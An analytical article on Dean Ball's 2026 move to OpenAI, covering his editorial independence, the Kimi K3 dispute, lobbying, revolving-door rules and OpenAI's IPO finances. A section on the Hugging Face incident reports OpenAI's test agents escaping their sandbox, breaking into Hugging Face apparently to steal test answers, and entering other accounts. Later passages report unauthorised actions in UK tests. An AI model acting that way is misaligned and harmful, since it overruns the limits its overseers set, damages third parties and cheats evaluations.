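The exceptions matter more for Ball than for most employees because he joined to learn how a frontier lab makes decisions about risk. If he disagreed with a decision to release a model, much of what he knew would probably be confidential. He could criticise the decision afterwards using public facts, but not publish the internal evidence that would make his criticism persuasive. When he was outside the company, he could write whatever he liked about labs, but he knew less about them.

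The terms also do not remove the ordinary pressures of a job. Ball may hesitate to embarrass colleagues whose cooperation his team needs. His pay is not public, but if it includes shares, as it does for many OpenAI employees, he would have a financial interest in the company's success. Ball expected few sharp disagreements because he had talked with OpenAI's leaders over several years and thought they shared many of his objectives. He also said he would have to find the right tone for the new role, as he had in government, and that he would decide this himself.

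The OpenAI blog works differently from Ball's newsletter, and his June promise of editorial independence did not mention the blog. Each of his posts there carries a note that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. The note makes clear that the posts are not company policy and do not commit OpenAI to anything, but it does not show who reviewed them before publication.

The launch post shows how this can affect the writing. Ball cited "the recent Hugging Face incident", in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks, as an example of AI acting outside human control. He did not mention that OpenAI had been testing those agents, as The Harvard Crimson later reported. The fact was public, and Ball may have assumed his readers knew it, but a writer at a think tank would probably have included it because it was OpenAI's own safety failure.

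### The July dispute over Kimi K3

The first public test of Ball's freedom came in his second week. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model that came close to some leading American ones at a much lower price, and promised to release the weights. Ball responded on X that weekend with a long series of comments. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises them, based on a Business Insider report, in *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026).

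Ball was surprised that China's government still allowed companies to release such powerful models openly, given the risks. He also thought open models could slow AI's progress by reducing investment. Most controversially, he guessed that the Trump administration would eventually realise its best strategy was to create a lot of regulatory risk around using Chinese open-weight models. Fear and uncertainty would then lead most American companies to avoid them, even without a ban.

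Critics saw this as an argument for regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it from competition. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it would gain customers if American companies were afraid to use a cheap Chinese alternative. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called it completely unacceptable to use regulatory uncertainty as a weapon. His position matched the Action Plan's support for open-weight models.

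Ball replied that he had made a prediction, not a recommendation. He said he supported open models until AI became too dangerous for them, and that it would be a sad day when that happened. His earlier work makes this believable, since he had long complained about legal uncertainty for AI companies and in March had condemned the government's use of its powers against Anthropic. But his wording, at least as 凤凰网 translated it, made it easy to read the prediction as a recommendation, because saying that officials will "realise" something is the best strategy suggests that the speaker agrees.

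The strategy would be poor on its merits. A company can read a published rule, work out whether it applies and challenge it in court, but it can't do any of this with a vague threat. Large companies could pay lawyers to assess the risk, while startups and universities would probably give up the cheaper model. This would conflict with the principle Ball published a month later, that the law should favour individuals and small organisations.

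Ball's worry about investment is better founded. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can run the model and charge little more than it costs to run. The developer then earns less from the model and has less money to train the next one. If every leading model were open, private companies might stop paying for the largest training runs, and governments might have to fund them instead. This may be what Ball had in mind when he wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape".

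Krywko (2026) quoted that post in the Scientific American article *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* and offered an ordinary commercial explanation for Moonshot's choice. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines, so it would spread much further than Moonshot could manage alone. Cheap models may also increase demand for chips. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the advanced chips, publicly backed open weights that same month, which suggests he did not expect them to reduce spending on AI.

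The safety argument against open-weight models is about control. A company that runs a closed model can block dangerous requests, suspend users and correct faults. It cannot do this for a copy that someone else has downloaded, and it cannot take the copy back. But the argument also serves OpenAI's commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed labs stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of such models. Ball's motives do not determine whether the warning is correct, but they do affect how much weight people give it.

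OpenAI itself took a softer public position. About a week after the dispute, it signed an open letter supporting open weights that Huang had shared, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. The letter called for more competition and less control by a handful of closed labs. Ball's posts conflicted with the position his employer had endorsed, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not dictate them.

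The episode is weaker evidence that he would speak against OpenAI's interests, since his warnings about a cheaper competitor served them. A better test would be public criticism of something OpenAI had done. The episode also showed that a contract can't fully protect his independence. Ball wrote under his own name, but headlines called him an OpenAI executive, and many readers took his opinions as the company's. He later said the hostility had made this kind of writing unproductive. The reaction to his job title discouraged him even though OpenAI had promised not to restrict what he wrote.

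In August he wrote, more cautiously, that radical decentralisation would not solve every problem but that individuals still needed broad access to AI. This is close to the position he defended in July, though he did not repeat the forecast about frightening companies away from Chinese models.

### Influence inside OpenAI

Public evidence that the team has changed a decision at OpenAI is circumstantial. Ball's launch post describes questions and principles but gives no example of a rule the team rewrote or a release it delayed. The lack of examples is unsurprising, because the team was only about six weeks old at the time.

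Some of OpenAI's later statements resemble Ball's writing. In October the company reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values that include human agency. On 30 November, twelve days after "The Silent Consensus" appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that there was reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also valued competition between companies, partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power.

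The resemblance is close enough to make some influence plausible. Ball's team works directly with the executives who would have approved both documents, and he had been writing about human control for months. But OpenAI held related views before he arrived. The policy agenda of 3 June listed "democratization" first among the company's five guiding principles, and Ball said he chose OpenAI partly because its leaders already shared many of his values. The similar language could therefore come from his advice, from the beliefs that led OpenAI to hire him, or from the wider public debate.

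Better evidence would be a colleague's account of a decision that the team changed, or an OpenAI document that credits the team with a particular rule. Decisions against OpenAI's commercial interests, such as postponing a release or giving outside auditors a new power, would be the most informative, because OpenAI could publish essays about human control without giving up revenue or speed.

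## Did hiring Ball strengthen OpenAI's standing with government?

There is little public evidence that it did. OpenAI already had better relations with the White House than Anthropic when it hired Ball. Over the following months, Altman and the company's global affairs staff handled the reported dealings with officials. Ball's most visible effect on the administration was a quarrel with a senior official and an adviser. In September OpenAI did endorse a bill that resembles his proposal for private certifiers, though nobody has publicly credited him with the decision.

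### OpenAI's position in June 2026

On the day Ball announced his move, Axios wrote that OpenAI had so far been "more deft at navigating Washington than its competition". By contrast, President Trump had ordered all federal agencies in February to stop using models from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic had sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic received the supply chain designation in March.

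On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it therefore had to switch both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available. The government did force the withdrawal, as The Next Web wrote, but by banning foreign access rather than ordering a recall. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the order when he cancelled it. "The controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn," he wrote, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

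Officials told Anthropic they had acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would probably unlock similar abilities in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. If that was true, the government was treating OpenAI more leniently over a comparable weakness. But Anthropic had an interest in saying this, and had itself described Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly.

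OpenAI had no such advantage with the states. On the same Friday, New York's attorney general served it with a subpoena as part of a wider investigation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). The subpoena covered advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, health data, and activities involving minors and older people. OpenAI confirmed the investigation, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that the company said it was cooperating. The figure of 42 attorneys general comes from press accounts such as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe*. New York and Colorado helped lead the investigation, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. Florida had separately sued OpenAI and Altman earlier in June,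 alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT to children and concealed serious risks.

### The political operation that Ball joined

OpenAI already had a presence in Washington before it hired Ball. Chris Lehane, who worked in Bill Clinton's White House, runs its global affairs department, which deals with governments. Ball's team is outside that department. The Revolving Door Project has also counted 22 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI, more than at any other AI company it tracks.

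OpenAI's lobbying budget was growing but still modest. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent record amounts on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to CNBC figures reported by Quartz (2026). The table combines first-quarter figures from Tech Oversight, a group critical of big technology companies, with second-quarter figures from Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics.

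| Company | Federal lobbying, January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

OpenAI also paid four outside lobbying firms a total of $660,000 in those six months, according to the Revolving Door Project. Companies normally include such payments in their own totals, so this money is probably already counted in OpenAI's. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in both quarters and had far worse relations with the administration, so lobbying money can't explain why OpenAI's relations were better.

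Political donations were much larger than lobbying spending. Tech Oversight reported that big technology companies had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the midterm elections. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a founding backer of Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. He and his wife also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. These were personal donations, but the gift to MAGA Inc. alone was about 20 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in its record quarter.

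Compared with all this, one policy thinker with a small team adds very little influence. To make a noticeable difference, Ball would have to contribute something that money and former Biden officials could not.

### What could a former official add?

Ball knew how this administration made decisions because he had negotiated the Action Plan with dozens of officials. He could tell OpenAI which agencies were likely to object to a proposal and what might satisfy them. He could also turn a general position into legislative text, as he had with his draft federal law.

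Ball also had useful contacts in government. Michael Kratsios, who still ran the White House science office, had brought him into government, according to the Revolving Door Project. Several people from the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball's think tank, also held federal posts. One of them, Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, was a senior adviser at CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, including OpenAI's.

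Contacts in government lose value when they leave their jobs. In a 2012 study, the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator earned about 24% less after that senator left office. The lobbyists' expertise hadn't changed, so clients had apparently been paying largely for access. David Sacks left his post as the president's AI adviser before Ball started at OpenAI, though he still advised the White House from outside.

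Ball might also persuade people who worry about AI safety and distrust OpenAI to listen to him. He had come to take catastrophic risks seriously, and he had defended Anthropic even though it annoyed his former colleagues. But he keeps his credibility with these critics by saying what he thinks of officials, and each time he does, those officials have less reason to take his calls.

### What did the law allow Ball to do?

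Section 207 of the federal criminal code restricts former officials' contacts with the government on behalf of a new employer, but it does not stop them from taking the job.

- **For life**, a former official may not represent anyone else before the government on a specific case, such as a contract, a grant or a lawsuit, that they worked on personally and substantially. A broad policy document doesn't count as a specific case, so Ball can discuss the Action Plan with officials on OpenAI's behalf.
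- **For two years**, the same ban covers specific cases that were pending under the official's responsibility during their last year in government. For Ball this would end in about August 2027, but a staff adviser is formally responsible for few cases.
- **For one year**, a "senior" official may not contact their former agency to influence its decisions. Seniority depends mainly on pay, and in 2025 the threshold was about $195,000 a year.

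It is unclear whether Ball earned enough to count as senior. If he did, the one-year ban ended around mid-August 2026, about six weeks after he joined OpenAI, because he had announced his departure from the White House on 11 August 2025. The ban might also have applied to the National Science Foundation, where he was an adviser as well. If he did not earn enough, he could contact his old office from his first day at OpenAI.

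Even under the rules for senior officials, Ball could have spent that year coaching OpenAI's lobbyists, speaking to members of Congress, or dealing with departments where he had not worked. Some presidents have imposed longer bans through an ethics pledge, but Trump revoked President Biden's pledge on 20 January 2025, almost three months before Ball arrived.

### The revolving-door debate

People often move between government and the companies it regulates, a pattern known as the revolving door. The Next Web wrote that when an author of the government's AI plan joins a leading AI company, it becomes harder to separate writing the rules from benefiting from them. The Revolving Door Project said Ball's work on data centres and state AI laws had matched OpenAI's interests. The group wants a future Democratic administration to keep people who have moved into the AI industry out of its senior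 AI posts.

One version of this charge is that an official may write rules to please a future employer. The evidence for this is weak in Ball's case. He started at OpenAI almost 11 months after leaving the White House, and he had argued against strict state AI rules well before he entered government.

The worry about access is harder to dismiss. Ball can reach people in government whom an ordinary citizen or a small startup can't, and the law lets him use most of those contacts. His move could also influence officials still in their posts, who can see that four months in the White House helped a colleague get a senior job at a frontier lab. Some may go easier on the companies they hope to join, even if Ball never asks anyone for a favour. Such leniency would be very hard to detect, because an official can nearly always give another reason for a decision.

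Graves and Bodach, the foundation's executives, called Ball's move "good news for continued American leadership at the frontier". They were praising him more than answering the critics, and he is still a fellow at their foundation. Ball's own record is a better defence. Less than a week before he announced his new job, he wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the order against Anthropic was an attack on that company or "extreme national-security hawkery", but he called it "simply cartoonish" either way.

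Ball did not soften his tone once the job was public. *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported on 21 June that he had criticised the administration for classifying its testing procedures and concentrating oversight in the intelligence agencies, which he thought could lead to "very scary outcomes". OpenAI was discussing its next model with the same administration at the time, and a company that only wanted to flatter the White House would have chosen someone quieter. His criticism is weaker evidence that he would resist OpenAI, because the company also wanted a clear and predictable testing process.

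### Federal decisions on OpenAI's models

A week after the news of Ball's hiring, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Office of Science and Technology Policy, where Ball used to work, was one of the two offices that made the request. Hiring him evidently didn't exempt OpenAI, though he was not due to start for another 11 days.

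Altman himself discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, and he told OpenAI's staff that this kind of release was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before the order against Anthropic, and so before it announced Ball's job. Fortune (2026) reported that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 had not reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own tests.

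CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and citing a 2 June executive order that ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had held back the wide release at the government's request.

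OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (Axios, 2026) quotes Altman as saying the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. Ball had started work three days before the release. He may have given informal advice before he started, but Axios' accounts of the talks mention Altman, Lutnick and technical staff, not him. If he counted as a senior official, the law would also have barred him from lobbying his old office until August.

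OpenAI delayed its full launch by about two weeks at the government's request, whereas Anthropic had to switch off models that customers were already using. OpenAI's early briefings probably helped, and Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Both causes came before Ball's arrival. OpenAI also had allies whose support did not depend on him. Sacks publicly warned that restricting access to America's best models would undercut the president's strategy, and Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) linked his comments to the limits on both companies.

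OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, raised fewer public difficulties with the government. Fried reported that OpenAI itself slowed the release to add safety tests, after finding that the model might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of organisations on 3 September. The Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos the same day, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI clearly still had the better relationship with the government, but these accounts don't connect that with Ball.

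### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Ball's comments in July about Chinese open-weight models turned some of the administration's most prominent voices on AI against him. Besides Sacks, he angered Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense. Ball had argued that when agencies such as the Pentagon blocked their own staff from using Chinese AI, they had already sent a message to the companies they regulate. Michael answered that this had happened through a "democratic process". Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that he also called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot".

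Axios wrote that the dispute could bring OpenAI more scrutiny. Michael had also publicly attacked Anthropic, which ended up in court against the government. But that fight was about the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models, while Ball had only expressed an opinion.

The quarrel also reached OpenAI's political allies. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called one of Ball's remarks "a stupid thing to say", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. His firm is a major donor to Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman also backs.

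There is no sign of lasting damage. A week later, Altman was preparing to brief the administration on a new model, according to *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026). *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that the industry's leaders received a warm welcome at the White House in early October. Still, Ball's contacts cannot have been much use to OpenAI in the second half of July, just before it needed support in government.

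### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. They also got into accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

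The White House reacted mildly after OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Kratsios received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, an official said in Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Six weeks earlier, the government had acted against Anthropic within hours or days over a possible way around a model's safeguards. It issued no comparable order against OpenAI.

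This contrast is the best evidence that OpenAI's good relations protected it. It is unclear whether Ball contributed. Kratsios was his former boss, but no published account says they discussed the incident, and the law may still have prevented Ball from lobbying Kratsios's office. The administration also had other reasons for restraint. Its own allies had recently criticized it for restricting American models, and the OpenAI agents had come from an internal test, so there was no public product to recall.

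Members of Congress were less patient. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had escaped its developer's control. Six House members from both parties proposed requiring security audits of the most powerful models. Senator Mark Warner, who had already proposed that the National Security Agency test models before release, said the incident showed why such tests were needed.

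In a letter on 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing. They wrote that they were particularly concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack while it was happening (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Dozens of public interest groups and academics called for a congressional investigation, FedScoop reported.

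Fifteen state attorneys general went further in a letter dated 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They accused OpenAI of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and told it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and immediately stop the kind of internal test that had led to the attack. All 15 are Republicans, so hiring a former adviser from a Republican White House did not protect OpenAI from them.

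More incidents came out in August. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorised actions on real outside services during the institute's tests, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Casar had asked OpenAI for its logs, and in a second letter his office called the company's 31 August reply "insufficient" because it did not include them.

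OpenAI's reply had cited independent assessments by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Ball has advised METR, but there is no evidence that he took part in its assessment, and none of the coverage shows him briefing lawmakers or drafting OpenAI's response. He spoke about the incident mainly as a warning of what was coming. At Harvard in October, he said that "one of the most significant sets of cybersecurity events in history" was under way, The Harvard Crimson reported.

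His team may have contributed in private. By September OpenAI had introduced stronger isolation for its research systems, wider monitoring of its models, and a required safety evaluation before staff could use a new model widely. Ball joined OpenAI to work on internal governance rules like these, but technical and security staff would have proposed many of them after such a failure anyway.

### The state investigation

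The investigation that began in June concerns consumer protection, which is far from Ball's work on catastrophic risk and the future of institutions. No source connects him with OpenAI's response to the investigation, and the terms of his job may keep him from commenting on it.

Ball's reputation would be of little help with states that oppose federal limits on their AI laws. Phil Weiser, the attorney general of Colorado, had threatened to sue over a federal order against those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The funding rule in the Action Plan that Ball drafted was an earlier step against state AI laws, so an official like Weiser would see Ball as an opponent on state power.

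### Legislation and OpenAI's positions

OpenAI changed its public position on regulation considerably in 2026, but the change began before Ball arrived. Its 3 June policy agenda already departed from the administration's approach to safety, according to the title of Farrell (2026), *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*. On 15 July, nine days after Ball started, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) called for federal testing led by CAISI, independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

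Lehane also promoted what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", the idea that if enough large states pass similar laws, they create a national standard in practice, which Congress can later adopt. He named California, New York and Illinois as the models. This approach differs from Ball's 2025 draft law, which would have overridden some state rules from the start. The goal of both is a single set of national rules, but OpenAI was now willing to let the states write them first. Lehane also welcomed a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override some state AI laws.

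OpenAI still preferred lighter rules than Anthropic in some places. On 21 July, the day it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it endorsed a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. Axios reported that Anthropic had backed a stronger version, which required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules.

By September OpenAI was asking for more government action. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) urged Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourned. He wanted companies to notify anyone whose systems their models had broken into during tests, obviously in response to the events of July. He also endorsed four California bills on independent assessors, AI auditors, chatbots used by young people, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse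 some of these bills, but Lehane said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

SB 813, the bill on independent assessors, is the closest match to Ball's ideas. It would let California designate private organisations to assess AI risks, much like the certifiers in his 2025 paper. Fathom, the non-profit where Ball had been a fellow, had campaigned for the bill. Ball would have been an obvious person for Lehane to ask about it, and OpenAI endorsed it two months after he joined.

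But OpenAI had supported independent audits before September, and Lehane wrote that it would still prefer to have them at the federal level. Ball's scheme was voluntary, while OpenAI was now calling for compulsory rules, and Lehane did not mention the liability limits Ball had wanted in return. The endorsement could reflect Ball's advice, OpenAI's desire to look responsible just after an embarrassing safety failure, or both. Lehane signed both statements and did not name Ball in either.

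### After the midterm elections

A hire from the Trump White House is most useful while Republicans control Washington. On 1 November, two days before the midterm elections, VandeHei and Allen wrote in *OpenAI's post-election power play* (2026) that they expected Democrats to win the House and AI companies to face a harsher Congress. Lehane and his team had been preparing proposals since August, including "speed limits" for the most powerful AI systems, agreements with communities near data centres, help for workers, and global standards led by the United States.

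Lehane told them that people should "always remain in control of this technology", which sounds a lot like Ball's lecture at Harvard ten days earlier. VandeHei and Allen credited the plan to Lehane's team and did not mention Ball. In a Democratic House, OpenAI's former Biden officials would probably have more useful contacts than Ball would.

OpenAI also kept recruiting from the Trump administration. On 2 November, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit* (Carter, 2026) reported that Driscoll would fill a new role working on how AI can improve national security. Driscoll is a much clearer example than Ball of a company hiring for access and seniority, because he had run one of the three military departments, while Ball had been a staff adviser for four months. However, federal law limits Driscoll's contacts with his old department for at least a year.

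## Did the hires help OpenAI towards a share listing?

The hires probably didn't help much. When OpenAI hired Shazeer and Ball in June 2026, it was preparing for a possible IPO that autumn. By December it expected to list in the first half of 2027, and it was struggling to complete a private funding round that it had already cut by a third. In the meantime, investors expressed doubts about losses, slowing sales and falling share prices across the AI industry, which neither man could have done much about in six months.

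### From the June filing to the December delay

Before OpenAI announced its IPO filing, Altman and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, disagreed about when to list, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. Fortune (2026) reported that Friar had privately worried that OpenAI was not ready for the disclosures that public companies have to make. The company had also missed its internal targets for the first quarter, the Wall Street Journal reported in April.

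When OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June, it said a listing might "be a while" but that the filing gave it the option to go sooner. Dina (2026) reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were advising on a listing that could come as early as the autumn.

On 25 June, a week after the news of the two hires, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. The newspaper's three sources said the company had originally aimed for the second half of 2026, according to trend.at's *OpenAI neigt zu Verschiebung des Börsengangs auf 2027* (2026). Advisers feared that interest in AI shares was fading. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI was considering a delay because technology shares were volatile, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles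 Advisers* (2026) recounts.

Altman had also reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower valuation and was holding out for $1 trillion, Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. The company had not held any pre-IPO meetings with investors. A week was too short for the hires to change anyone's mind about OpenAI's prospects, so the delay is weak evidence of whether the hires impressed investors.

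In August Friar told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Altman then ruled out 2026. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he told Fortune on 12 September.

Three days later the Financial Times reported that investors had approached OpenAI about a private round at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. The next day the New York Times reported that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. Dina (2026) compared the reports in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* and noted that the extra money could let the company postpone its IPO by one or two quarters.

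By the end of October OpenAI had lowered its target for the round from $30 billion to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares, according to a Financial Times report that Dina (2026) summarised in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November. Two investors told Reuters for *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) that the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX had taken part.

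On 1 December the Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the talks, reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to join its fundraising and now planned to list in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* gives the revised terms as no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September OpenAI had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. On those figures, OpenAI was still up to $9 billion short.

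Friar said on television that the higher valuation came from a media report and never from OpenAI (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Regardless of that dispute, OpenAI had raised just over a third of the $30 billion by early December.

### OpenAI's valuation and finances

The $1.25 trillion is a pre-money valuation, which excludes the new investors' cash. OpenAI's previous round, in March, raised $122 billion. Some reports value the company at $730 billion in that round and others at $852 billion, which includes the $122 billion.

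Friar described the November price as almost 50% higher than in March. She compared November's pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion with March's post-money valuation of $852 billion. This is the right comparison for someone who invested in March, whose shares gained about 47% if OpenAI issued few other shares in between. OpenAI's value therefore rose a great deal after June, though by less than the company had reportedly hoped.

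Revenue also rose, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, according to Gizmodo. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, or 1.7 times OpenAI's. This implies that OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter. Friar's growth figure for the third quarter was 70%, but OpenAI told the Financial Times that this referred to annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. When sales speed up during a quarter, the annualised figure at the end of it grows faster than the quarter's total.

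But OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target, the Wall Street Journal reported. Landymore (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, a summary of the report, that insiders largely blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, released on 17 November. A model released in mid-November can't explain flat revenue in October, so demand had probably weakened before the launch.

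OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*. OpenAI looks likely to meet the 2026 forecast. At an annualised $50 billion, the fourth quarter would bring in about $12.5 billion and take the year's total to almost exactly $35 billion. The 2027 forecast is much harder to meet, because annualised revenue would have to reach about $160 billion by December if it started the year at $50 billion and rose by the same amount each month.

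Spending has also exceeded the company's plans. The Information reported that OpenAI could burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. According to Huxiu, the 2026 figure is 80% more than the company expected at the start of the year, so it must have originally expected about $25 billion. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including the cost of shares awarded to staff.

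The Next Web put OpenAI's spending in 2025 at $34 billion, while other reports gave a net loss larger than that, at about $39 billion. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion, so spending of $34 billion would have left an operating loss of about $21 billion. If both figures are right, the other $18 billion or so of the net loss came from outside the company's ordinary operations.

Non-cash accounting charges are the most likely explanation. Until it restructured in October 2025, OpenAI had financed itself partly by selling investors rights to future profits, which could later turn into shares. Accounting rules can require a company to record a loss when such rights gain value, so OpenAI's rising valuation may have increased its net loss. The $21 billion is a better guide to how much the business itself lost.

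OpenAI needs money to cover these losses, but it did not need an immediate IPO to get it. Investors committed $122 billion in March, more than the $85 billion the company may burn across 2026 and 2027. Some of the investors' money arrives in instalments, and OpenAI has other obligations, but it had enough backing to wait for a better price.

### Anthropic listed first

Anthropic announced its confidential filing a week before OpenAI did and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised about $81 billion in the largest IPO on record. The table compares the two companies. OpenAI's results come from press reports, and Anthropic's operating loss comes from its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public.

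| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation at the time of the June filings | $852 billion | $965 billion |
| Revenue, July to September | about $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September | about $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Money raised in November | about $11 billion, privately | about $81 billion, in the IPO |
| Valuation in November | $1.25 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |

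For every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, OpenAI lost about $1.35 and Anthropic lost about three cents. Both companies were selling shares while investors were nervous. Anthropic also accepted a lower valuation than the roughly $2 trillion some investors had expected. But it completed its sale, while OpenAI was still looking for investors to fill a much smaller round.

Anthropic's record IPO weakens the case that Ball was valuable to OpenAI's investors. Anthropic went public despite its disputes with the Pentagon and the White House, and only five months after export controls forced it to switch off its newest models. Investors evidently cared more about sales and losses than about a company's standing in Washington, or they expected the disputes to pass.

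### Why investors hesitated

Investors' concerns about OpenAI in 2026 were mostly financial. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that some shareholders were disappointed by OpenAI's second-quarter results because they had hoped to see it catching up with Anthropic. Landymore reported that investors also disliked OpenAI's habit of using annualised revenue to justify its spending and wanted a clearer picture of its finances.

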